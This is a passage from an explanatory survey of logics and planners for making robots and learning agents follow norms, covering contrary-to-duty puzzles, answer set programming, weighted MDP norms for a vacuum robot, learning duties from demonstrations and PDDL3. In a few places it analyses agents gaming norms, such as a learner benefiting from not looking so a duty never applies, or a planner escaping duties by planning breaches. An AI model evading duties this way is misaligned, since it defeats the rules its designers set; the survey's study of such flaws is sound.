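| Asked, undressed, highly distressed | open | a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o |

Because these formulas use the "if … then" of classical logic, the translation writes every exception into the conditions so that no two lines apply at once. Someone therefore has to think of each exception beforehand, and the formula can grow with the square of the rule's length.

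The rule also places no limits on the robot when nobody has asked, because a is then false and all three lines are true whatever the robot does. A robot that opened the curtains on an undressed resident to get more light for cleaning would therefore comply, though hardly anyone would find that acceptable.

### From a sensor reading to a goal

Suppose the robot hears the request and its camera shows that the resident is dressed. It sets a and d to true. A solver then checks whether the rule, a and d together entail o, meaning that o is true in every assignment of truth values that makes all three true. The entailment holds, so the robot must open the curtains, and the planner receives the goal that the curtains are open at some later time. Troquard and colleagues also check that no spurious obligations follow, such as a duty to explain. They ran the rule in two logic programming systems and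 got the expected results, but they describe the planning step without building it.

The solver derives the obligation from a single reading, so the goal "eventually the curtains are open" would be out of date if the resident started to undress while the robot crossed the room. The robot could repeat the derivation at the window, or the designer could give the planner the prohibition as a constraint on every step: "always, if the user is undressed and not highly distressed, the robot does not open the curtains".

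If the camera doesn't show whether a calm resident is dressed, the propositional version entails neither o nor n. The logic programs treat anything they can't establish as false. If the camera misses a resident's clothing, they therefore treat the resident as undressed and the curtains stay closed, which is a cautious mistake. But if the robot misses a resident's distress, they treat the resident as calm, and the exception meant to help that person doesn't apply.

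Working out what a set of SLEEC rules entails is coNP-complete, even if every condition and obligation is a single variable or its negation, so no known method avoids exponential running time in the worst case. The problem can be solved in polynomial time if all the conditions are negated variables and all the obligations are unnegated ones. The worst case is unlikely to be a problem for a care robot with a few dozen rules like this one. When the robot has a definite reading for every condition, it only has to find the line that applies.

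A solver can also test whether a set of rules is consistent, which Troquard and colleagues claim as one advantage of their translation. But the obligations o and n are separate variables, and the translation allows both to be true. Suppose the home adds the rule "if it is night, the robot does not open the curtains". When a dressed resident asks at night, both o and n follow, and the solver finds no inconsistency. It detects the conflict only if the engineer adds ¬(o ∧ n) by hand.

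### Why repair duties defeat hard constraints

When the robot opens the curtains for a distressed resident, it uses an exception and breaks no norm. A contrary-to-duty obligation, by contrast, applies only when a norm is breached. Claßen and Delgrande's 2020 conference paper, *Dyadic Obligations over Complex Actions as Deontic Constraints in the Situation Calculus*, gives the example of a household robot that should not touch a precious old vase, but should be gentle if it has to move it.

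The example is a harmless version of the "gentle murder" that James Forrester described in 1984. In Forrester's example, Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does, he ought to do so gently. Smith does murder Jones, so he ought to murder him gently. In standard deontic logic, whatever follows from an obligatory act is also obligatory. Murdering gently is murdering, so Smith ought to murder Jones, which contradicts the first statement. By the same reasoning, a robot that moves the vase ought to move it.

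Roderick Chisholm had published a related puzzle in 1963. You ought to help your neighbour. If you help, you ought to tell them you are coming. If you don't help, you ought not to tell them you are coming. You don't help. These four statements seem consistent, and none seems to follow from the others. Yet the usual ways of writing them in standard deontic logic either produce a contradiction or make one of them redundant.

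A planner with hard constraints does not derive these contradictions, but it makes the repair duty useless. As hard constraints, the two norms about the vase become "always, the robot does not move the vase" and "always, if the robot moves the vase, it does so gently". Any plan that satisfies the first also satisfies the second, because the vase never moves. Deleting the second norm would therefore not change the set of admissible plans.

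Suppose the vase blocks the only way out for someone in a wheelchair, and the robot has to clear the way. Every plan that does so breaks the first norm, so the planner returns no plan, without considering how gently the robot would move the vase. If the robot has already moved the vase by mistake, no continuation is admissible, just as after the unauthorised painkiller. The planner can use a repair duty only if it can compare plans that break a norm.

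### Scoring whole histories

Claßen and Delgrande make the comparison in the situation calculus, a version of first-order logic for reasoning about actions and change. A situation is a history of actions. S₀ is the initial situation, and do(a, s) is the situation that results from doing action a in situation s. For example, do(put down the vase, do(lift the vase, S₀)) is the situation after lifting the vase and then putting it down. Facts that can change are called fluents, and they take a situation as an argument. For each fluent, an axiom defines its value after an action based on what was true before.

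They also let an action have "aspects", which describe how the agent performs it. Moving the vase gently is then a special case of moving it, just as murdering gently is a special case of murdering.

A norm has the form δ ⇒ γ, meaning that an agent committed to doing δ ought to do γ. Such norms are *prima facie* obligations, general principles that may conflict. An *all-things-considered* obligation is what the agent ought to do in a particular situation after weighing them. In the story about the painkiller, both duties are prima facie obligations, and the robot must determine which act is obligatory all things considered. Claßen and Delgrande determine this from a ranking of histories. Given that the agent is doing δ, γ is obligatory if it covers exactly the best-ranked ways of doing δ.

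They work through Forrester's murder. Here is the same procedure for the vase, with two norms:

- whatever the robot does, it ought not to move the vase;
- if it moves the vase, it ought to do so gently.

1. Find the actions that satisfy both norms. These are all the actions that do not move the vase, and they get rank 0.
2. Look for norms whose "if" part cannot happen while the robot obeys every norm. The norm about gentleness is one, because it applies only if the robot moves the vase. Keep that norm and set the other aside.
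3. Find the actions that satisfy the remaining norm and have no rank yet. Moving the vase gently is the only one, and it gets rank 1.
4. The robot can move the vase while obeying the remaining norm, so no norm is left for a further round. Moving the vase roughly gets rank 2.

The compilation writes these ranks into the action theory as a number, bad(a, s), and adds them up along the history:

ideal(S₀) = 0

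ideal(do(a, s)) = ideal(s) + bad(a, s)

A higher value of "ideal" is worse, despite the name. The planner minimises this number as it might minimise fuel, so it needs no deontic logic. Claßen and Delgrande prove that the compiled number matches the ranking under certain conditions. They also note that the situation calculus is closely related to PDDL, so ordinary planners should be able to use the norms, but they report no experiments.

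With the compiled norms, the planner leaves the vase alone if it can reach the goal that way. If it can't, it returns a plan that moves the vase gently. An earlier breach adds the same amount to every continuation, so it doesn't affect which continuation is best. This solves both of the problems that hard constraints caused, but the norms are now soft. A designer who wants something close to a prohibition has to make the planner minimise "ideal" first and compare ordinary costs only between plans that tie.

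Adding the ranks also means that moving the vase gently twice scores 2, the same as moving it roughly once, and that three gentle moves score worse than one rough one. The ranks were only meant to put actions in order, but adding them treats a rough move as exactly twice as bad as a gentle one.

Chisholm's puzzle requires the planner to remember the previous action, because telling comes before helping. The compilation adds a fluent, Did[tell], which is true immediately after the agent has told the neighbour. The conditional norm "if you help, tell them first" then contributes to the following scores:

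| Two consecutive actions | Score for the second |
| --- | --- |
| Tell, then help | 0 |
| Something other than telling, then help | 1 |
| Something other than telling, then something other than helping | 1 |
| Tell, then something other than helping | 2 |

Announcing help and not providing it gets the worst score, which seems right. But turning up unannounced scores no better than staying at home. Once the robot has failed to tell the neighbour, helping does not improve its score, even though helping was the main duty.

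Claßen and Delgrande acknowledge another defect in their method. Given the norms "do not eat with your hands" and "eat pizza with your hands", it assigns rank 1 to eating pizza with one's hands, so the agent should generally avoid pizza. They borrowed the ranking method from research on what is normally true, where an exception is merely unusual, so when it is used to rank conduct, an innocent exception gets the same rank as a minor offence.

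### Repair duties in answer set programming

Other researchers use answer set programming (ASP), in which the programmer describes a problem as a list of rules and a solver finds the answer sets. An answer set is a set of facts that satisfies all the rules and contains only facts that some rule supports. ASP distinguishes strong negation, written -p, which means that p is definitely false, from "not p", which means only that nothing supports p.

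Gupta, Rajasekharan and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling (Deontic) Modal Operators With the s(CASP) Goal-directed Predicated Answer Set Programming*, encode obligations as global constraints, so "p is obligatory" becomes a rule that rejects any answer set without p. Alone, this would make the repair duty as useless as before, so they disable the constraint when a fact that breaks the obligation has support elsewhere in the program. With Chisholm's norms, the solver finds two admissible worlds, one in which Jones goes to help and tells his neighbours and one in which he does neither.

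If Jones has already decided to stay at home, this is the right advice. But it is too weak as a constraint on a planner, because the two worlds rank equally and Jones may choose either. Similarly, the encoding of Forrester's puzzle accepts both a world in which Smith kills gently and one in which he doesn't kill. A robot could then escape any duty that has a repair clause by planning to break it. To prevent this, the designer would have to let only observed breaches switch off a duty, not breaches the planner proposes.

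*Representing Normative Reasoning in Answer Set Programming Using Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, 2022) avoids the problem by representing norms as weak constraints, which a solution can break for a penalty. Each constraint has a weight and a priority level. The solver minimises the total weight of broken constraints at the highest level, and uses lower levels only to decide between solutions that tie there. In one example, the agent has promised to meet a friend for dinner (level 2) when his child needs to go to hospital (level 3). The solver returns the trip to the hospital, and would do so however many dinner promises the agent had to break.

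In Hatschka's encoding of Chisholm's puzzle, the solver recommends that Jones go and tell, as long as he can go. If the program contains the fact that Jones does not go, then in the only answer set he is forbidden to tell. So a breach triggers the repair duty, but the agent has no reason to commit a breach.

Once Smith kills Jones, however, the original duty no longer appears in the answer set. The set instead contains the obligation to kill gently and the statement that killing is *not* forbidden, because a hard rule in Hatschka's program bars the agent from doing anything the answer set marks as forbidden. The statement is best read as a judgement about what remains to be done, all things considered. The breach is recorded only as a penalty in the solver's output, so a robot that had to report or apologise for what it did would need to check that penalty.

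### The vegetarian Pacman

Hatschka also applied the method to an agent that plays the video game Pacman. Pacman collects pellets in a maze while avoiding two ghosts. Eating a large pellet temporarily frightens the ghosts, and he can then eat them for points. Neufeld and colleagues (2021) had trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from its scores which moves to make. They added a normative supervisor that identifies for the agent which moves comply with a set of norms. The "vegan" norms forbid Pacman to eat any ghost, and the "vegetarian" norms forbid him to eat the blue one. Their supervisor used defeasible deontic logic, which Hatschka replaced with weak constraints.

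The supervisor judges moves, so it cannot directly apply a norm about eating. Hatschka lists the positions from which Pacman's next move could end with a ghost being eaten, and forbids those moves. This turns "do not eat the blue ghost" into 32 weak constraints on coordinates and directions. Moving towards a frightened ghost breaks a level 4 constraint if the ghost is right next to Pacman, and a level 3 constraint if it is slightly further away. Moving towards a corner that both are approaching also breaks a level 3 constraint. Standing still beside a frightened ghost breaks a level 2 constraint, because the ghost might walk into Pacman.

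A vegan Pacman, who should not eat ghosts, is in a corridor with walls to the north and south and a frightened ghost immediately to his east and west. The constraints count against moving east, moving west and standing still, so no move satisfies the norms. If all these constraints were hard, the supervisor would have no move to offer. But they can be given up, and a hard rule requires that at least one of the five options remain permitted, so the solver drops the constraint with the lowest priority. Pacman stands still, which is his least bad option, although he might still eat a ghost.

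Much like the ethical governor, the supervisor looks only one move ahead, so it can't stop Pacman from entering the corridor. Hatschka mentions this kind of trap and a case where Pacman eats a large pellet just as a ghost reaches him from the side, and so eats the ghost immediately afterwards. A planner that searched several moves ahead could sometimes avoid both.

### Adding deadlines and fines

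Neither of these ASP encodings has a general account of how duties persist over time. *Tackling Temporal Deontic Challenges with Equilibrium Logic* (Soldà, Cabalar et al., 2025) provides one in a logic called DeoTEL, which combines linear temporal logic with the logic behind ASP and adds operators for obligation (O) and prohibition (F). DeoTEL represents obligations separately from facts in each state, so a state can contain both "quarantine is obligatory" and "the person is not in quarantine". This combination is a violation, which can trigger other norms.

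Their main example is a set of pandemic rules for a person:

- After a positive test, stay in quarantine until you test negative.
- If you test positive while in quarantine, report your quarantine before you test negative.
- While you are breaking the duty to quarantine, do not report that you are in quarantine.
- If you break the duty to quarantine, pay a fine by the end of the month.

Staying in quarantine is a maintenance obligation, which the person must meet at every moment until it ends, while reporting is an achievement obligation, which the person must meet once before a deadline. DeoTEL handles both with a "repeater", an auxiliary item that carries a duty from one state to the next until a stopping condition occurs or another norm cancels it. The duty to quarantine stops if the lockdown ends. An explicit permission to leave in an emergency can suspend the duty until the emergency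 is over, which makes it a strong permission.

Suppose someone tests positive on day 1 while in quarantine, goes out on day 2, and is still out when a negative test result arrives on day 3. They have not yet reported anything.

| Day | What happens | Norms in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Positive test, in quarantine | must quarantine; must report before the negative test |
| 2 | Goes out | must quarantine (broken); must not report; must pay a fine by the end of the month |
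| 3 | Still out, negative test | must quarantine (broken); must report now; must not report; the fine is still due |

The fine is the kind of repair duty that hard constraints could not express, and defeasible deontic logic has a special operator for it. Going out on day 2 creates a duty to pay the fine, which remains in force after the quarantine ends. The duty to quarantine also continues after the breach on day 2, so a person who stays out on day 3 breaks it again. In Hatschka's encoding, the duty to quarantine would vanish on day 2.

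DeoTEL is so expressive that deciding whether a theory has a solution is EXPSPACE-complete, so the memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the theory. For a restricted fragment, the problem is PSPACE-complete and polynomial memory is enough. This fragment can still express classical planning problems with norms in the preconditions and goals. Soldà and colleagues show how to translate DeoTEL for existing solvers but leave an implementation to future work, so nobody yet knows how it would perform on a robot.

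### When a fact is both obligatory and forbidden

On day 3, reporting is both obligatory and forbidden. The approaches differ most in what they do with such a case:

| Approach | Treatment of a fact that is both obligatory and forbidden |
| --- | --- |
| Troquard and colleagues | Both obligations follow, and the solver finds no inconsistency unless the engineer has added a rule against the pair |
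| Claßen and Delgrande | A more specific norm prevails; two unconditional norms that flatly contradict each other leave every action without a rank |
| Gupta and colleagues | Never both in one answer set; two plain constraints leave no answer set, unless one norm can switch off the other |
| Hatschka | Never both in one answer set; the norm with the higher priority prevails, and a tie gives two answer sets |
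| Soldà and colleagues | Both may hold in one state, provided that the fact itself is settled as true or false, so that one of the norms is broken |

Ties are common enough to matter. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man torn between joining the French resistance and staying with his ageing mother. Gupta and colleagues encode these two duties so that fulfilling either cancels the other, which gives two admissible worlds. Hatschka uses a simpler example, in which a person ought to meet Mary and ought not to meet her. His program also returns two answers, and it needs no special rule because weak constraints can be violated. In both cases, something outside the norms has to choose. For Pacman, that would be the trained agent, which picks the move with the highest expected score.

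A DeoTEL program with no information on whether the person reports on day 3 has no solution. Once the designer adds that the person either reports or doesn't, the program has two solutions, each recording one broken norm. DeoTEL doesn't rank violations, so a planner would need a separate instruction on which breach to prefer.

Gupta and colleagues criticize an earlier logic by Cabalar, Ciabattoni and van der Torre, which DeoTEL extends. They find it counterintuitive that an answer could contain both an obligation and a prohibition of the same thing. In their test case, a cottage by the sea must have a fence, and they count it as a fault that the program still returns an answer when a cottage by the sea has no fence. But a missing fence breaches that duty, and a program that rejects the case can't work out who has to put up the fence, or by when.

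## A cleaning robot and a shopping agent: norms when outcomes are uncertain

Most of the methods described so far assume that an action has exactly the effects the designer wrote down. But real grippers sometimes drop things, and people walk into rooms at unpredictable moments. Planners for such settings use a Markov decision process (MDP). Its solution, called a policy (π), assigns an action to every state the robot might reach.

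A plan either passes the test "always not φ" or fails it. A policy may pass on one run and fail on the next, even though the robot follows the same rule both times. The planner can only calculate the probability that a run satisfies the norm, and look for the policy that makes this probability highest:

maximise over π:  Pr(always not φ | π)

Even that can be useless over long periods. Suppose a robot has to pass a vase every hour and has a 1% chance of touching it each time, however carefully it steers. Its chance of making 100 passes without touching the vase is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. On an endless run, the chance is zero both for this robot and for a careless one that hits the vase on every second pass, so the planner would rate them as equally good.

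One remedy is to keep the norm as a constraint but set the required probability of compliance below 1. Makarova and Abbas (2025), in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use norms such as "with probability at least 0.85, avoid the hazard until you reach the goal". Their algorithm starts from a policy that meets the threshold and tries to increase the reward by changing one action at a time, discarding any change that would push the probability below the threshold. In a test on a small grid, the best policy had a 0.9 probability of reaching the goal safely. The algorithm often stopped at a compliant policy with less reward, and even with random exploration it found the best one in at most 42 of 100 runs.

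The 0.85 threshold needs a justification. Makarova and Abbas say that engineers often derive such thresholds from component failure rates and from a broader argument about what is acceptable where the system will operate. But a threshold also lets the robot take as much risk as it allows. If driving close to the hazard saves time, a policy that is safe with probability 0.85 beats one that is safe with probability 0.99, because both are admissible and the riskier one earns more reward. If no policy reaches the threshold, the algorithm has no policy to start from. Makarova and Abbas do not yet deal with conflicts between norms.

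### Four norms for a vacuum cleaner

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, had earlier tried a different remedy, which lets the robot break a norm but penalizes it for doing so. They simulated a vacuum-cleaning robot that shares some rooms with a person who wanders at random and sometimes makes a mess. A mess may take several time steps to clean, and it may damage the robot or injure a person who walks into the room.

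The robot has a battery and a stock of "health". Vacuuming for one step removes one unit of dirt and uses two units of battery. Waiting for one step uses one unit of battery, or adds three if the robot is docked. A docked robot can only wait or undock. The robot can't restore lost health, and when its battery or health runs out, it can do nothing more. The robot can also warn a person in the same room about a mess in another room, and the person can then enter that room without being injured.

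Kasenberg and Scheutz gave the robot four norms, each weighted by importance. In the formulas, G means "always" and U means "until".

| Norm | Kind | Formula | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| N1: keep all rooms clean | duty | G roomsClean | 1 |
| N2: do not get damaged | safety norm | G ¬robotDamaged | 200 |
| N3: do not injure people or allow them to be injured | moral norm | ∀x. G human(x) → ¬injured(x) | 40,000 |
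| N4: do not talk to people while they are speaking | social norm | ∀h. G (human(h) → (¬talk(r) U ¬talking(h))) | 5 |

The formulas contain no deontic operators, because Kasenberg and Scheutz treat every norm as an obligation. Cleaning, which would be the goal in an ordinary planner, is the lowest-weighted of the four norms.

N1 has the same problem as the norm about the vase. The person will eventually make a mess, and from that moment "always clean" is false, whatever the robot does. *Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines a norm conflict as any situation in which the probability of obeying all the norms is zero. By that definition, the robot has a conflict even if N1 is its only norm.

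### From formulas to a policy

The planner has to track each norm over time because the robot's position and battery level do not show what happened earlier.

1. A program turns each formula into an automaton, a small state machine that reads the facts true at each time step and records how the norm stands.
2. The planner joins the automata to the MDP. A state of this "product MDP" consists of a physical state together with the current state of every automaton.
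3. It looks for groups of these combined states in which the robot can stay forever while satisfying the formulas.
4. It solves a linear program to find the actions that give the highest probability of reaching such a group.

Xu Chu Ding and co-workers had published this procedure in 2011. It gives no guidance when the highest achievable probability is zero, because every policy then ties for best. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore added a choice for each norm at every time step: the robot either keeps the norm or suspends it. If the robot suspends a norm, its automaton ignores that time step and the robot incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight. The cost of a whole run is:

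violation cost = Σₜ γᵗ × (total weight of the norms suspended at step t)

The discount factor γ is slightly less than 1, which keeps the sum finite even if the run never ends. The planner then finds the policy with the lowest expected violation cost using value iteration, which repeatedly updates the expected future cost of each state until the values converge. If several actions tie, another program can choose the one that earns the most reward, so the agent never accepts a higher expected violation cost to gain reward.

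With this method, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for each step while a room is dirty, so it has a reason to clean up quickly after a breach. The hard constraint "always clean" gave it no such reason, because one breach violated the constraint for the rest of the run.

Kasenberg and Scheutz illustrate the weighing on a grid of 3 × 2 squares, where each move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends the agent in a random direction. The agent should always be in the goal square (weight 1) and never in the bad square (weight w), which lies on the direct route. If every move succeeds, the two routes cost:

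- through the bad square: 1 + w, since the agent suspends both norms for one step;
- around it: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² = 2.9701, since the agent suspends only the first norm, but for three steps.

With w = 1, the direct route costs 2 and the agent goes through the bad square. With w = 5, the direct route costs 6 and the agent goes around. If every move succeeds, the agent switches routes at about w = 2, but the norm itself doesn't determine whether its weight should be above or below 2.

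### People, robots and floors

In one test, a robot with the goal of vacuuming until the room was clean vacuumed for as long as its battery allowed, docked, recharged a little, undocked, and repeated this until it had finished. It had to suspend the goal while it recharged in order to achieve it later, and nobody had programmed that sequence. Kasenberg and Scheutz also ran four scenarios with the vacuum cleaner's norms and judged its behaviour reasonable and norm-conforming in all of them. Kasenberg writes in a summary that the results "matched our intuition", so the only measure of acceptability was the researchers' own judgement.

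The weights determine what the robot would do in other cases. With γ = 0.99, the value used in the grid and cleaning tests, the total penalty for a norm that stays broken forever is 100 times its weight. The penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever is 100, less than the penalty for one step of damage to the robot (200). The penalty for a robot that stays damaged forever is 20,000, less than the penalty for one step of injury to a person (40,000). So if outcomes are certain and the breaches start at the same time, the robot puts people before itself and itself before the floor. It would also interrupt a conversation to warn someone of a harmful mess, since the penalty for one step of rudeness is only 5.

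This order no longer always holds when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the robot can prevent a possible injury by cleaning up a mess, but doing so would permanently damage the robot. If the injury would last one step, the robot acts only if the risk is greater than 50%, because below that the expected penalty for the injury is less than the 20,000 penalty for the damage. If the injury would last forever, the risk has to exceed 0.5%. Below these thresholds, the robot protects itself and leaves the person at risk. Readers of the table of weights would probably assume that a norm weighted 200 times higher always takes priority.

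Discounting causes a similar problem. One step of injury 1,100 steps from now has a discounted penalty of about 0.6, less than the penalty for one step of a dirty floor today. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether a planner should discount distant violations. Some discounting is hard to avoid in this method, because a norm that stays broken forever would otherwise have an infinite penalty.

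The planner's computing time and memory use grow exponentially with the number of norms, because each norm adds its own automaton and doubles the number of choices at every step. With four norms, the robot has 16 combinations of "keep" and "suspend" for each physical action, and with twenty it would have more than a million. Kasenberg and Scheutz report no running times, but they say the method quickly becomes intractable even for moderately sized sets of norms. They suggest having the robot consider only the norms likely to be relevant. The planner also needs the probability of every outcome, which robots rarely have.

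### A shopper that learns its duties by watching

The vacuum cleaner's designers also had to supply every formula and weight by hand. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz instead compute the weights from behaviour. Given the norms and some observed behaviour, their algorithm searches for the weights that would bring the best policy closest to what the observed agent did. Kasenberg also describes a method for learning the formulas, which favours simple norms that the observed agent breaks less than an agent acting at random would.

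In *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, Scheutz and Little (2025) use demonstrations more directly and do not use weights. Their agent shops in a simulated supermarket, where it must fetch a basket, collect the items on a list, pay and leave. Twelve monitors detect norm violations, including shoplifting, running into other shoppers, putting food back on the wrong shelf and blocking the exit.

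When the agent first sees an expert perform an action in some state, it marks that action as obligatory there. If it later sees an expert do something else in the same state, it marks both actions as permitted instead. It treats states that no expert visited as forbidden. The agent then learns the task by trial and error, with these norms as hard constraints. It must take the obligatory action where there is one, and elsewhere it can choose only among the permitted actions.

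For the subtask of finding the basket, the supermarket is a grid of 437 squares, or 349 without the inaccessible squares and the goal squares. From 1,000 demonstrations, the agent learned an obligatory action for 278 of the 349, about 80%, which left it little to explore. Scheutz and Little compared this agent with two other learners. One used Q-learning, a standard method that estimates from experience how much future reward each action brings. The other used inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from demonstrations what reward the expert was pursuing.

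| Learner | Learns from | Speed on the basket task | Norm violations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with learned duties | demonstrations, then trial and error | succeeds nearly every time from the start | none |
| Q-learning | trial and error, with a penalty of 50 per violation | performs well after about 1,500 episodes | during training and afterwards |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | demonstrations | about 50 hours of training | during training and afterwards |

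On the full shopping trip, a Q-learning agent could commit more than 50 violations per episode at the start of training. That would rule out training it in a real shop, so an agent that commits none has a practical advantage.

The speed comparison is less impressive than it looks, because the new agent learns faster only after another agent has done the exploring. The expert in the basket task was itself a Q-learning agent, which needed 2,500 training episodes, with a penalty for each violation, before it could demonstrate the task. Learning from demonstrations saves effort if people provide them or if many robots can learn from one expert, but Scheutz and Little did not test either case.

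The agent broke no norms largely because actions in this simulation always have the same effects, and it only does what a norm-abiding expert did in the same place. This design would not prevent violations of every norm. The basket learner sees only its position, but some norms also depend on time, such as the one against standing too close to the exit for too long. If the experts had walked past the exit in both directions, the learner could go back and forth there while exploring and block the exit, even though each step was permitted.

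If actions could fail, the agent might also end up on a square that no expert had visited. It would treat the square as forbidden but have no guidance on how to leave it. Scheutz and Little suggest that it could try actions until it returns to a square that experts had visited, or consult its more general duties or a large pre-trained model.

### What a demonstration can show about a duty

If the expert follows the norms, a single demonstration can establish that an action is permissible, but not that it is obligatory. An observer can't tell whether the expert chose the action because it was the only acceptable one, the quickest or just the usual one.

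In the basket task, the expert lost one point of reward per step and so took short routes. The learning rule turned these routes into duties about which way to step on each of 278 floor squares, although no shop has such norms. This does no harm while the learner is shopping for the same basket in the same shop. But if someone asked why it had turned left at the bread, it would report an obligation, when the turn was only a short cut.

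Scheutz and Little also look for more general duties by comparing two complete shopping trips and noting which facts changed between the places visited on both. The agent concluded that it has to get a basket, put items in it, pay, and leave the shop. Paying is a moral and legal duty, but a customer who carries one lemon to the checkout by hand has done nothing wrong. The results nevertheless list paying and getting a basket as obligations of the same form. To tell them apart, the learner would need to see what experts do when a duty is inconvenient, for example whether they still pay when the checkout is unattended.

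More demonstrations can only weaken the low-level duties, because the rule turns obligations into permissions and never the reverse. This is sensible if every expert is reliable. But if one expert pushes past another shopper in a state where 999 other experts waited, pushing becomes permitted in that state, and the learner has no way to detect that the one expert did wrong.

Flawless demonstrations also can't teach a robot what to do after it breaks a norm, because they contain no violations. A shopping agent that has only seen people pay won't learn that someone who forgot to pay should go back. Kasenberg points out that observed behaviour may also be a compromise between conflicting norms. A robot that sees someone interrupt another person to warn them of a wet floor shouldn't conclude that interrupting is generally permitted.

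### Choosing the lesser evil on uncertain beliefs

The vacuum cleaner's planner assumes that the robot always knows which state it is in. In *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026) drop this assumption ("doxastic" means "concerning belief"). They write Bc for "the agent believes c" and B̂c for "the agent considers c possible". Let c mean that there is a cyclist to the right of an autonomous car, and r that the car moves right. The norm F(r | Bc) forbids moving right if the car believes a cyclist is there. The more cautious norm F(r | B̂c) forbids moving right unless the car can rule out a cyclist.

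In their optimisation problem, the designer lists the facts, the agent's beliefs, the possible decisions and the norms, and gives each norm n a positive whole number v(n) as its weight. The cost of a decision d is the total weight of the norms it breaks in the worst situation that fits the agent's beliefs:

cost(d) = max over situations w compatible with the beliefs of Σ v(n), for all norms n that d breaks in w

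The agent chooses the decision with the lowest cost. In one example, an emergency vehicle approaches a car from behind. The car should move right to let the vehicle pass (weight 1) but must not move right if a cyclist is there (weight 2), and the cyclist's presence is uncertain.

| Decision | Cost if no cyclist is there | Cost if a cyclist is there | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
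| Stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The car stays where it is. If it knew there was no cyclist, it would move. The vacuum cleaner's planner would move the car whenever 2p is less than 1, where p is the probability of a cyclist, so it would move even with a 49% chance of breaking the more important norm. The worst-case rule avoids that risk, but it also keeps the car in the ambulance's way when the chance of a cyclist is one in a million. Engesser and Ciabattoni reply that averaging is unjustified because the possible situations need not be equally likely. That is a good reason not to invent probabilities, but a car whose sensors provide reliable ones should presumably use them.

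They also show how to remove the conflict by rewriting the norms in terms of beliefs. The car should move right if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and can rule out a cyclist. It must not move right if it can't rule out a cyclist. These two conditions are never true together, so the norms can't conflict. If all the norms have this form and the agent's beliefs are true, the decision that looks best to the agent is also the best one given the facts.

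For norms in this form, a program can quickly translate the problem into weighted partial MaxSAT, in which a solver must satisfy some clauses and incurs a penalty for each of the others it leaves unsatisfied. Such solvers already exist, although the worst cases are still hard. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented or tested the translation.

Rewriting the norms also changes what counts as a breach. A car with a broken sensor on its right side can never rule out a cyclist there, so it never has a duty to make way and commits no breach even when the ambulance waits beside an empty lane. A learning agent could even benefit from not looking. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) addresses such norm avoidance. It records separately whether the agent complied with a norm and whether something defeated the norm, and it distinguishes defeats the agent caused from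 those with external causes. A designer could then hold the car responsible if it looked away, but not if a stone cracked its camera.

Adding up the weights lets the agent reach a decision every time, even when the same act is both obligatory and forbidden, and report which norms it broke. It also handles repair duties without special treatment. Moving the precious vase gently breaks one norm, and moving it roughly breaks that norm and a second one. Since every weight is positive, moving it roughly always has the higher total.

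Engesser and Ciabattoni describe the sum as "a sort of utilitarian perspective" that combines violations into a single measure of harm. But the weights are attached to norms rather than consequences, so hitting two cyclists counts the same as hitting one unless the designer writes a separate norm for each cyclist. Minor violations can also outweigh a serious one. If staying put would break three small traffic rules of weight 1 each, the car would move into the cyclist's path, because that violation has a weight of 2 and the other three total 3. To prevent this, the designer has to give the norm about cyclists more weight than all the lesser norms together, and check the weights again whenever someone adds a norm. Hatschka's priority levels avoid this problem because lower levels only break ties.

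Exceptions are also a problem. Engesser and Ciabattoni handle them by giving the more specific norm a higher weight, so an agent that rightly follows the exception still incurs a penalty for breaking the general rule. If the agent can choose its dinner, it will not choose pizza, to avoid that penalty, just as it would under Claßen and Delgrande's ranking. The designer can prevent this by writing the exception into the general rule's condition, as Troquard and colleagues do for the curtains.

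## Ethical rules in a standard planning language: Principles2Plan

Kasenberg and Scheutz had to build a special planner for the vacuum cleaner's norms. Many designers would rather use an existing planner, and most existing planners take PDDL as input. The original PDDL has preconditions and goals but no direct way to state what must hold throughout a plan, as most prohibitions require. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long added one in 2005 with an extension called PDDL3.

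### Conditions on a whole plan

PDDL3 adds a section for constraints on the sequence of states that a plan passes through. The constraint "always φ" requires φ in every state, "sometime φ" requires it in at least one state, and "at end φ" requires it in the last state.

Suppose a household robot in the kitchen has to fetch a parcel from the porch. The shortest way leads through a bedroom where Anna is asleep. The front door is locked, but the robot can unlock it. The household has one prohibition (stay out of the bedroom) and one obligation (leave the front door locked):

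```
(:constraints (and
    (always (not (robot-in bedroom)))
    (at end (locked front-door))))
```

| Plan | Always not in the bedroom | At end locked | Sometime locked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Go through the bedroom, fetch the parcel, lock the door | fails | holds | holds |
| Go through the hall, fetch the parcel, leave the door unlocked | holds | fails | holds |
| Go through the hall, fetch the parcel, lock the door | holds | holds | holds |

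Only the last plan is admissible. If the designer had written the obligation with "sometime", it would have excluded no plans, because the door was already locked before the robot moved. "Sometime" suits a duty to do something once, such as reminding Anna to take her tablets. For a duty with a trigger, PDDL3 has "sometime-after". It can require that whenever there is water on the kitchen floor, the fact "Anna has been warned" holds then or later.

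All these conditions are hard unless the designer marks them as preferences, which makes them soft. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022) mention in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* that Jackson and co-workers encoded moral norms as PDDL3 constraints in 2021.

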